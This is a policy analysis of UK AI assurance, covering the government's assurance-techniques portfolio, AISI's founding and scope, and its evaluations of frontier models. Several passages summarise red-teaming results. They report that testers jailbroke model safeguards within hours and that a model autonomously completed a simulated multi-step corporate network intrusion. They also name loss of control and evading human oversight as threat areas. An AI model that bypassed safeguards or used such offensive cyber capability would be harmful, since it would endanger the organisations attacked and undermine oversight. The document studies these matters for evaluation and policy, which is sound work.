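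The portfolio has no filter for general-purpose models. Readers can filter by "Natural language processing and generation" or "Virtual agents or artificial conversational interfaces", but either may also return older and simpler systems. Searching for the keywords "LLM", "generative", "chatbot" and "red team" is a better way to start.

### How many entries there are

Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques*, an undated note for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports 72 case studies in the portfolio. The note mentions the RTA, a name the unit took in February 2024, so it dates from then or later. On 16 June 2026 the total was 75, according to *Document type*, a GOV.UK technical documentation page that counts the entries in the site's search index.

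The providers include companies, research institutes and public bodies. The Food Standards Agency submitted an entry on a trial system that helps decide which businesses to inspect first for food hygiene. FairNow, which sells AI management software, submitted one on the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. *Advanced Evaluation of AI-Powered Identity Verification Systems* describes how the British testing company Advai compares products that check people's identities online and looks for ways to fool them. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York contributed software for setting out the argument that a system is trustworthy.

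A few providers account for a noticeable share of the portfolio. In December 2023, *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal* (Carruthers, 2023) announced eight entries from Advai. If all eight are still there, Advai wrote more than a tenth of the portfolio.

At least five of the 75 entries concern large language models:

- Advai's *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, from 12 December 2023, is about attacking a model in order to set limits on its output.
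- Resaro, a testing company, audited a writing tool for bias. The OECD's copy of the entry has the date 3 October 2024.
- ClearBank's *Safeguarding generative AI use cases in a regulated fintech banking API* covers a bank's checks on its own tools.
- CarefulAI's *Prompt-LLM Improvement Method (PLIM)* is a way of building test questions for a particular use.
- FairNow's chatbot test, which also appears as OECD's *Conversational AI And Chatbot Bias Assessment*, compares a chatbot's answers to people of different races and genders.

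By the roadmap's definitions, the second and fifth are bias audits and the others come closest to performance testing. The count of five is a minimum, because some general risk management tools may also cover language models. Three of the ten example entries in GOV.UK's technical documentation are on this list. If those ten were typical, about 22 entries in the whole portfolio would cover language models, but the documentation does not show how its editors chose the examples.

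### Whether the government still updates it

The only date on the guide to the portfolio is 7 June 2023, but the text refers to the RTA, so somebody must have edited it after February 2024 without recording the change. The department listed the portfolio again as a publication on 30 January 2025 and has recorded no updates to that listing.

The department last changed the search page on 9 April 2026, so somebody is still maintaining it. But the portfolio has gained a net total of only three entries since Whittaker's count, which probably dates from before DSIT broke up the RTA in January 2025. The portfolio is still open, but either new case studies have nearly stopped arriving or the department has nearly stopped publishing them. It is best read mostly as a record of what firms offered in 2023 and 2024, and the models on the market have changed a great deal since then.

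### Three of the language-model entries in detail

**Resaro's bias audit** is the most fully described. A Singapore government agency hired Resaro to test a tool that uses a language model to help teachers write testimonials for students' university and scholarship applications. The agency wanted to find out, before wider release, whether the tool wrote differently about students because of their gender or race. GovTech Singapore's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, the client's own account, gives the tool's name as Appraiser.

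Resaro generated a large variety of testimonials from prompts that varied students' academic results, activities and personal qualities as well as their gender and race. It scored the text for sentiment (how positive it was) and formality. It also sorted the adjectives into seven categories associated with gender stereotypes, including assertiveness and concern for others. It then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

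score = a + (b × gender) + (c × race) + (d × other attributes) + error

If b is clearly different from zero and large enough to matter, the tool writes differently about boys and girls who have the same record. The same applies to c for race.

Resaro doesn't give these estimates in its entry or say whether it found bias, but it refers to publication of the audit's results. It also reports two problems it wasn't looking for. The tool invented details in a small proportion of testimonials and had a limited understanding of the local context. The agency then dealt with both through the product's design and its guardrails, the controls placed around a model to block unwanted requests or answers.

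This audit fits the accounting model best of the five. Resaro was independent of the agency, and it measured something identifiable against a criterion that most people would accept. Resaro also warned that the agency would need to repeat such audits more often if the underlying "foundation model" changed. Any product built on somebody else's model has the same problem, because the supplier can replace the model after the audit. The term "foundation model" appears in none of the main assurance documents.

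**Advai's guardrail framework** starts with adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Advai uses the resulting failures to set guardrails that keep the model within limits chosen by the client. It says the attacks are relevant to a broad range of language models because it optimised them on several models with different architectures. This entry therefore comes closest of the five to testing general-purpose models as a class.

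The client's limits are about business, however. Advai wants the model to be able to "speak on a business' behalf" without breaching the company's ethics or rules. Advai doesn't name a model it has tested or say how often its attacks succeed, with or without the guardrails. It acknowledges that there is "no guarantee" the measures will be fully effective, but says they shift the balance of risk in favour of deploying the model. Readers can learn from this entry that the service exists, but they can't compare it with a rival's.

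ClearBank's evaluation of the language models it uses is first-party assurance. The models sort client enquiries and complaints, review internal policies and help screen new clients. They work by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. ClearBank tracks whether the software finds the right documents, whether the answers are correct, and whether the model invents facts or uses abusive language. It scores summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording also appears in the model's version. Expert staff also review the answers.

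ClearBank does not report any of these scores or a threshold for an acceptable one. It can trace an answer to its source documents and to the exact version of the model that produced it, which would help anyone investigating a failure. Under the government's definition, the bank measures and evaluates, but as far as the entry shows, it communicates the findings only to its own staff.

The other two entries have the same gap. FairNow gives no findings, though it acknowledges that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a test's outcome. CarefulAI has at least three experts approve each test question. It says its method cuts the time needed to get acceptable answers tenfold and the number of trial interactions from tens of thousands to between 150 and 750, but it supplies no data for either claim.

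### Whether any entry tests for a dangerous capability

None of the five language-model entries tests whether a model could help someone mount a cyber attack, make a weapon or cause large-scale harm. FairNow says its assessment "is not designed to measure a chatbot's safety or security posture". The search page has no category for such tests, so checking all 75 entries would mean opening each one.

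The word "security" can easily mislead a reader of the portfolio. In Advai's entries, as in most commercial work on AI security, the AI system is the target, and the tester asks whether an attacker could trick it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the tester asks whether an attacker could use the system against somebody else. A model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. For example, a company's chatbot might resist every attempt to make it insult customers while the model underneath can write working attack code for anyone with direct access to it.

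The portfolio entry that comes closest to addressing high-stakes risk is The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, which is aimed at security agencies that buy AI from industry. The institute designed a system card for these agencies, a standard document in which a supplier records evidence on a system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The card includes space for any red-teaming results. The institute also recommends contract clauses that require suppliers to share information, because it expects some to be reluctant.

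This could be useful to an agency that buys a product built on a frontier model. But the card is a form for recording red-team results, and the entry doesn't explain how to do the red teaming or what result should stop a purchase. It mainly addresses whether a system is safe for the agency to deploy, and doesn't cover what the same model might enable members of the public to do.

Of the four questions, the portfolio gets a clear yes only on models, since several entries explicitly cover language models. On risk the answer is no, because the harms it covers are bias, invented facts, abusive language and damage to a business. On method, it offers techniques for those harms but none for dangerous capabilities, and it gives nobody responsibility for testing such capabilities. The department's guide directs readers to the AI Standards Hub, the OECD catalogue and the Open Data Institute's work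 on data, but not to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which already existed when the guide was last revised. A developer with a question about weapons would therefore not learn from the portfolio that AISI evaluates risky capabilities.

### What a self-submitted catalogue can show

An entry in the portfolio is reasonable evidence that a firm offers a technique and is willing to describe it publicly, but weak evidence that the technique works, because firms are mostly describing their own products. Buyers can use the portfolio to find firms to approach, and regulators can use it to see which harms suppliers think their customers will pay to avoid.

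The number of entries is a poor guide to the size of the market. DSIT counted 524 suppliers of AI assurance in the UK in 2024. The portfolio's 75 entries would represent only about a seventh of them if each came from a different supplier, and the real share is lower because eight came from Advai. The portfolio is also not a random sample, since firms that want publicity have more reason to take part than firms with confidential clients.

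Portfolio entries can leave out a lot about testing. Advai's guardrail entry, for example, gives less detail than *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), published by AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing. The 2025 document describes how Advai tested CheckMate, a language-model system that classifies material people send it, for three agreed risks: misclassification, harmful content and denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unusable. Advai ran sets of malicious inputs against the system, and a team of experts wrote more, some of them unrelated to the system's normal subject. Automatic classifiers and a second language model then judged the responses, and people reviewed them. These tests covered one product's behaviour under attack, not dangerous capabilities.

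Carruthers also described Advai as a partner of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of AISI, but did not explain what work this involved. Advai (2024) wrote that before the recent surge of interest in AI, the Ministry of Defence was the only organisation that wanted this kind of testing. Defence work is often secret, so a public catalogue may leave out the most relevant experience in the market.

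The lack of an entry on dangerous capabilities is only weak evidence that British firms can't test for them. Some may do so under contract without disclosing it, and publishing a detailed method could help the people the tests are meant to stop. The simplest explanation is probably commercial, since the customer in all five language-model entries is an organisation worried about its own product, not about what strangers could do with the underlying model.

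## The AI Security Institute and the separate route for the most capable models

The CDEI had no technique for dangerous capabilities to include in its portfolio. By the time the portfolio opened in June 2023, ministers had begun to assign that problem elsewhere, first to a planned risk-monitoring team and then, in November 2023, to AISI. The two lines of work continued in parallel for more than a year before a technology secretary clearly told Parliament, in February 2025, what each covered.

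### The white paper of March 2023

The white paper behind the context-based approach, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), gave regulators five principles to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no legal force. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, used the example of a chatbot to explain the focus on how AI is used. She said summarising a long article carries very different risks from giving medical advice, even if the underlying technology is the same.

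The UK government discussed foundation models in a separate section. It considered large language models covered by the framework but unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It noted that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It still judged specific regulation premature because early rules might stifle innovation, and it was wary of holding developers responsible for whatever third parties did with their models.

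Under this plan, the government expected assurance techniques and technical standards to help firms manage risk along the supply chain, because a few organisations supply foundation models and many more build on them. It did not say which technique would suit a general-purpose model. The faults it described, false answers that sound credible and defects that spread to other products, are problems for buyers.

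The government planned a separate central function to monitor risks that fall between regulators, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks. It also suggested tracking the computing power that developers use in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The white paper therefore covers both models and risks, but it sets out no assurance method, and the central function was supposed to monitor risks, not test models.

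### Why highly capable models strain the context-based approach

Eleven months later, ministers were more worried about the gap. The UK government's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the context-based approach for "the large majority of AI systems" but made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", which it defined in almost the same words as frontier AI.

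It gave three main reasons. First, one flaw in such a model can cause harm in many sectors at once. For example, if hospitals and recruiters both rely on a biased model, both may discriminate. Second, because the model has many uses, it falls partly within the remit of several regulators, none of which fully covers it. Third, regulators mostly enforce rules against the firm that deploys AI, which may be badly placed to find or fix a fault that the developer introduced.

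The government illustrated the last point with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because the foundation model inside it, made by a company outside the UK, learned from biased employment data. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it is the least able of the three companies to correct the model.

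Both worked examples are about discrimination, but the argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities. Ms Smith, the rejected applicant, can at least sue the employer. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write attack code, the last person in the chain is the criminal, and no firm has deployed the model for that purpose. The UK government made a similar point when it wrote that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems had the least clear legal responsibilities, and that existing regulation covered these systems least even though they presented some of the greatest potential risk. It thought existing regulators were more likely to cover highly capable narrow models, such as one built only for biology.

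For the time being, the government relied on voluntary measures. Seven frontier companies had published their safety policies at its request before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and leading developers had pledged to give AISI priority access to their systems. The government conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and it expected to need binding rules eventually.

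The response covers assurance and AISI in different places. Assurance is on page 16, under "public trust", with the portfolio and the AI Standards Hub as examples. AISI has a box on page 30, in the part on highly capable systems. The government did not explain there how assurance findings might reach AISI, or how AISI's findings might reach assurance providers.

### What the government set up AISI to do

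The government launched AISI at the summit and described it in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which began with £100 million and three jobs: safety research, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. AISI took the first job and the other two stayed with DSIT's policy teams, so the government was already separating safety from adoption when it created the institute.

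AISI's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

The UK government argued that a public body should do the testing because developers' own tests had no common standard of quality and outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that tests touching on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This last reason best explains the separate route, because commercial assessors who can learn to audit a recruitment tool cannot easily get classified information about weapons.

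The founding paper mentions the assurance market twice. The government cited the portfolio as an example of private work on evaluation, then said that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that made them. It also promised that AISI would support existing assurance and evaluation companies rather than compete with them.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds of test in February 2024:

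- Automated assessments put large sets of questions to a model. They are broad but shallow, and they help testers decide where to look harder.
- Red teams of subject experts probe what a model can do, as well as trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help and what they can do with existing tools such as internet search.
- Agent evaluations test systems that plan, use tools and act with some independence.

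The 2021 roadmap had included neither red teaming nor uplift studies.

In early results, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Testers working with the company Faculty AI broke through one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. The evidence on hacking was weaker. AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that language models might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks, but they based this on expert judgement and did not compare against novices working without a model.

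### How AISI chooses models and gets access to them

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models, so it chose them by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities. It based the estimate on the computing power used in training and on how accessible the model was likely to be, and it hoped to replace these rough indicators with better ones. AISI considers both openly released models and those behind access controls, as well as narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

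AISI did not attach numbers to these criteria, so a developer can't use them to work out whether its model will be tested, and a customer can't assume that a product contains a model AISI has examined. *Our First Year*, published in November 2024 by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported evaluations of 16 models, far fewer than were on the market.

Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that AISI's evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The companies had originally pledged access to the taskforce, and the government said only that it would seek the same for AISI. In late 2024, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI on testing. AISI also tests public models, which requires no permission, so a company's refusal would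 matter most before release, when a warning is most useful.

### What AISI says it does not do

In the founding paper, the government states that the Institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations are not a pass/fail test, and their goal is not to designate any system as "safe".

In 2024, the AI Safety Institute called its work a "secondary check" and said its evaluations were not comprehensive. It gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and planned to publish only a selection of results. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses a model's safety.

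These limits are sensible for a young science, and the UK government doubted that available techniques could justify calling any system safe. They also make AISI's work nearly the opposite of a financial audit, because its methods are confidential and it warns even the developer not to treat its feedback as guaranteed.

Ministers sometimes promised more than AISI did. The response states flatly that AISI's testing "will identify systems with potentially hazardous capabilities", but the government had written three months earlier that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of what a system can do. AISI had no power of its own to stop a release. If it finds a dangerous capability, the response says it will, "where appropriate", discuss safety measures with the developer and work with the government's risk managers and regulators.

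### The change of name and scope in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* defined its focus as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

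Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places", such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition. He said that work on AI assurance was making sure that the country adopted AI "safely and responsibly across the economy", while AISI concentrated on serious risks with security implications. He added that AISI would test models from any country, open or closed.

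People disagreed about how much had changed. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the renaming as a significant change in the government's approach to safety. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the government appeared to be turning from safety towards national security. Kyle maintained that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

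The table compares the areas that AISI or ministers named at four points in time. The last column comes from the government's summary of the Frontier AI Trends Report.

| Area | Nov 2023 | Feb 2024 | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
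| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Persuasion or influence | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Ruled out | Not named |

Hogarth was right that nothing would change on weapons and hacking, which had been part of the institute's work from the beginning. Loss of control also remained a concern. Kyle cited the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come from models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. But the claim was wrong about bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had published a test of the career advice that a language model gave to invented teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to one with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, and 13% of the time when the parents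 were less well off.

Moving bias to the assurance route also changes what gets tested. The career-advice study tested a model, while the bias audits in the portfolio mostly test products, such as the tool for writing testimonials that Resaro tested for a client. Auditors may therefore have to find the same model bias again in each product that uses the model.

### Findings in aggregate: the Frontier AI Trends Report

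AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. It drew on two years of tests, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the main figures:

- Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year in which a model first completed an expert-level task.
- Models could finish hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, against less than 5% two years before.
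- They outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.
- AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The Frontier AI Trends Report is good evidence about the direction of the technology, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says policymakers will use it to inform their decisions. The report is little help to somebody choosing a product. The government wrote that protection "still varies across companies", but its announcement did not name the companies that did well. The government also cautioned that the report was not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk, and was not meant to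 recommend policy.

Figures like these also go out of date quickly. The government reported in December that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, then found that two newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, had substantially exceeded even that pace.

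### One evaluation against the five elements

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Airbus Protect (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on the model the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. This evaluation is a fair test of how far an AISI evaluation resembles assurance, because it concerns one named model and one dangerous capability.

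AISI tested models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built practice networks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

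Of the three parties to an assurance engagement, Anthropic is the responsible party and AISI the practitioner. AISI is independent of Anthropic in the ordinary sense, but the trade department's stricter test is whether an assessor is independent of anyone with an interest in the outcome. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services in the same press release as AISI's new name, and it hopes the partnership will help the economy. This gives the government an interest in the outcome, though a much weaker one than a developer has in its own product.

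The assurance user is harder to identify. AISI's mission is to inform governments, and its post ends with advice on what organisations that an attacker might target should do now. It did not write for customers, and few organisations could have become customers anyway. This taxpayer-funded check partly solves a problem with the 2021 assurance model, in which the potential victims of a dangerous capability had nobody to commission a check for them.

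**Subject matter.** This element fits well because the model is named, the tasks are defined, and another team with the same practice networks could repeat the measurement. But the results apply only to the version tested, and the one for Cooling Tower was out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later, and that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

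AISI reported success rates, difficulty levels and comparisons with other models, but set no score at which the model would count as too dangerous to release. The bias diagram in the February 2024 guidance separates choosing metrics from deciding what result is acceptable, and AISI did only the first. The CDEI wanted the assurance user to have a say in disputed criteria, but an evaluation with no definite user has nobody in that role.

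Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that AISI was working with industry, academics and other governments to define thresholds, after countries at a summit in Seoul agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. Ilott and Leung gave chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as examples, but did not mention hacking.

AISI acknowledged that its practice networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also stopped each attempt at a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and expected the model to do better with more. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a small sample that is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). This uncertainty matters less for AISI's purpose, because a single success is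 enough to show that the model can do the task.

The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had been given network access. The Institute could not say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Potential targets can rely on AISI's finding that a model now exists that could take over a weak network. AISI advised them to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs. A buyer learns much less from the post. A bank that wanted to give Mythos Preview to its own security team would need to know whether the model stays within the systems it is told to test, and whether Anthropic's controls would stop an employee from misusing it. AISI did not report on either in this post. The bank would learn that the model is good at breaking into networks,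 which may be why a security team would want to buy it.

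## The 2024 guidance and market report

If a bank buys a product built on a model that AISI has tested, somebody still needs to check the product itself. In 2024 the government published two documents about the firms that might do this, *Introduction to AI assurance* in February and *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* in November. Both mention AISI, but neither states that it tests models.

### The February guidance

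In *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024), a blog post published the day after the guidance, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit presented the guidance as a way to put the white paper's five principles into practice and promised to update it regularly. The published guidance has only its original date and still uses the name AI Safety Institute.

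The 2024 guidance defines six assurance techniques, compared with nine in the 2021 roadmap. Impact evaluation, certification and performance testing no longer have their own entries, although the guidance mentions certification and performance testing in passing. Performance testing was the roadmap technique closest to a test for dangerous capabilities.

### The frontier AI box, sentence by sentence

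The box on frontier AI is five sentences long, which makes it shorter than another box about a professional association for privacy specialists.

The government first states that assurance "is also relevant at the 'frontier' of AI". This is a weak claim, since a technique can be relevant to a model without working on it. The government had defined frontier AI for the Bletchley summit three months earlier but did not repeat the definition, so a reader can't tell from the box which models the claim covers.

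Next it cites the Bletchley Declaration, which countries signed at the summit, and says the signatories recommended that firms "implement assurance measures". Governments, not companies, signed the Declaration, so the recommendation placed no duty on developers.

The third sentence lists safety testing, evaluations, and mechanisms for accountability and transparency as ways to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities of frontier AI models". It is the most useful sentence in the box because it treats testing a model's capabilities as a form of assurance. But the signatories had been more specific at Bletchley, where they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and acknowledged that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. The government kept their general phrase and left out the examples.

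The last two sentences hand the topic over to AISI, which "is developing the sociotechnical infrastructure needed to identify potential risks", meaning infrastructure that covers people and institutions as well as software. AISI will also offer new tools to reduce the risks, "further expanding the AI assurance ecosystem in the UK". The government could have been more concrete, since AISI described the four kinds of test it used on models that same month. The government also presented AISI as part of the assurance ecosystem here, but a year later Kyle told Parliament that assurance and AISI did different jobs.

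The rest of the guidance offers little help to a developer who wants to act on the box. It ends with five steps for organisations: consider existing regulations, train staff, review internal governance, look out for new guidance from regulators, and take part in standards work. None of these steps involves AISI, and AISI did not write any of the nine further resources listed.

Just before the box, the guidance explains the context-based approach, but it never mentions that ministers had made an exception for highly capable general-purpose models that same month. It refers to their response to the white paper consultation only as the source of initial advice for regulators.

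### The sentence on existential risk

The government mentions existential risk in one sentence, where it contrasts "notable debate" about such risks with "significant, and more immediate, concerns" such as bias, loss of privacy and job losses.

In the first half, the government reports a debate without taking a side. In the second, it accepts that the concerns are significant. It says that other problems are nearer, which someone who takes extinction seriously could also believe. It does not say that existential risk is unlikely or unimportant.

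For a reader checking coverage, it matters more that the sentence leaves out AI help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. This risk falls between arguments about human extinction and problems like bias in a recruitment tool, and the guidance covers it only with the general phrase in the frontier box.

### The six worked cases

Each of the six techniques has an invented example.

| Technique | Organisation | What the AI does | Who checks it |
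|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Online education platform | Personalises video content | The company's own staff |
| Impact assessment | Waste collection company | Manages waste sorting | The company, using a public toolkit |
| Bias audit | Growing company | Sifts job candidates | Outside auditor |
| Compliance audit | Manufacturer expanding abroad | Supports manufacturing | Outside service provider |
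| Conformity assessment | Large technology company | Not specified | Accredited certification body |
| Formal verification | Bank | Helps assess mortgage applications | Consultancy |

None of these cases explicitly involves a frontier model. The recruitment company built and trained its own system, so the cases also omit the common situation in which a firm buys a product based on someone else's general-purpose model. Only the technology company might be selling such a model, since the government doesn't describe its products. But it relies on a certificate against "applicable product standards", and the guidance lists no product standard that covers dangerous capabilities.

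The government also claims too much in the mortgage case, writing that formal verification "ensures that any potential risks or errors are identified" before the bank uses the model. Formal verification can't find a risk that nobody wrote into the requirements, a weakness the CDEI had pointed out in performance testing.

Models such as GPT-4 are in scope for assurance. For models and systems, the government suggests impact assessments, bias audits and performance testing, which should help ensure that they "function as intended". This is the only part of the guidance that gives developers of general-purpose models something to do, and it leads them to test for accuracy and bias.

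### The research behind the November report

The RTA commissioned the research for the November report from three contractors. Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a contract worth £159,725, running from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024, that appears to be for this work. A report on AI security from Imperial College London dates the finished study to May 2024.

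The consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders in financial services, recruitment and self-driving vehicles. Houghton and King (2024) summarised the answers in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*. For Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), researchers held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who each attended two sessions a week apart.

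All of this work was finished by June 2024, a month before the general election, so the evidence predates both the government that published it and that government's promise of binding rules.

The survey was mainly about vocabulary. Only 10% of respondents preferred the term "AI assurance", while 30% preferred "AI governance", and an interviewee at a bank called the official term "too woolly". Another interviewee, who develops self-driving vehicles, raised the question of evidence, the fourth of the accountants' five elements, by asking "how much evidence is enough evidence?"

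Houghton and King also asked which techniques the respondents had heard of. Red teaming came last at 35%, just behind model cards (short documents describing a model's properties) at 37%. The respondents were mostly firms that buy or use AI, so the result suggests that most potential customers would not know to ask for the kind of test that AISI uses to look for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't show that a third of these firms do red teaming or could judge the results. It also isn't evidence about frontier developers, because there are too few of them to affect a survey of this size.

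The focus groups discussed four uses of AI: personalised healthcare, lesson planning, unlocking a phone with facial recognition, and driverless cars. None was a general-purpose model, although a few participants had used ChatGPT. Some of their comments still apply well to frontier models. Participants were wary of the term "performance testing", for example, because better performance might make AI more powerful without protecting the public from it. The November report uses the focus groups mainly as evidence that people want independent checks and simple signs of approval such as kitemarks.

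The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that "shortcuts" can often build trust effectively. Relying on them is awkward for frontier AI, because a shortcut builds trust whether or not the product deserves it, and AISI has been careful not to let anyone treat its tests as a mark of approval.

### What the market figures count

The 524 suppliers that DSIT counted break down as follows:

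- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, such as large consultancies
- 84 specialist assurance companies
- 33 companies that use AI and assure it in-house

Together these firms employ an estimated 12,572 people and contribute £1.01 billion to the economy in gross value added, of which the specialists account for £0.36 billion. DSIT compared the 84 specialists with the 17 identified in a 2023 government study and took the difference as a sign of rapid growth, though the studies used different methods and might have produced different counts anyway.

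The department thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, up from £1.01 billion in 2024, if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, and more if the government removed some of the barriers. Reaching £6.53 billion would take growth of about 18% a year. Within a year, in September 2025, the UK government forecast over £18.8 billion for 2035, which would take about 30% a year.

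None of these figures measures how many firms could test a model for dangerous capabilities. DSIT divided suppliers' products and services into advice and training on procedures, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. The second group would include both a firm that sells a bias dashboard and one that tests language models by attacking them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which UK regulators coordinate their work, interviewed assurance providers and found that they dealt with accuracy, risk, and ethical questions such as bias and fairness.

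DSIT noted that the UK had no system for checking whether assurance tools can find and reduce harms. It also cited research by the non-profit World Privacy Forum, which found problematic metrics in about 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed. If buyers can't yet tell whether a bias tool works, they will find it even harder to judge a test for rare and severe harms, because a test that misses a harm may give the same result as a test of a safe model.

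### The risks the department named

In its own summary of AI risks, DSIT listed bias, privacy, and social and economic effects such as job losses, as it had in February, but left out existential risk. The research also found that business leaders worried mostly about physical, economic and psychological harm that could damage their reputation, and members of the public about wrong medical diagnoses and the loss of human contact. The department does not name cyber attacks, weapons or loss of human control as risks of AI anywhere in the report.

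DSIT wrote that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation and may not appreciate how it could help with "the full spectrum of risks". It didn't explain what the full spectrum includes.

The contractor Thinks Insight & Strategy wrote that job losses, the loss of human connection and the use of AI by "bad actors" to spread mass misinformation are outside the scope of AI assurance. But the government included job losses among the concerns that make assurance necessary, and its February definition of risk assessment covers misinformation and other malicious uses. The contractor's view isn't government policy, but DSIT published it as an annex without comment. If applied consistently, the contractor's view would probably also exclude criminal hacking, which is also a harm to society caused by people misusing a working system.

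### The argument about access to models

The November report's most important argument for frontier models is that independent assessors can't design suitable tools without access to how a model was produced. DSIT used this to explain why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers. But it also gave reasons not to leave assurance to developers. They may lack legal, ethical or sociological expertise and may tolerate more risk than the people who use their products, and the public doesn't trust a profit-making developer to judge its own product.

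That last claim is too general. Resaro's audit of the Singapore testimonial tool, for instance, relied on the text the tool produced, and many bias audits can work this way.

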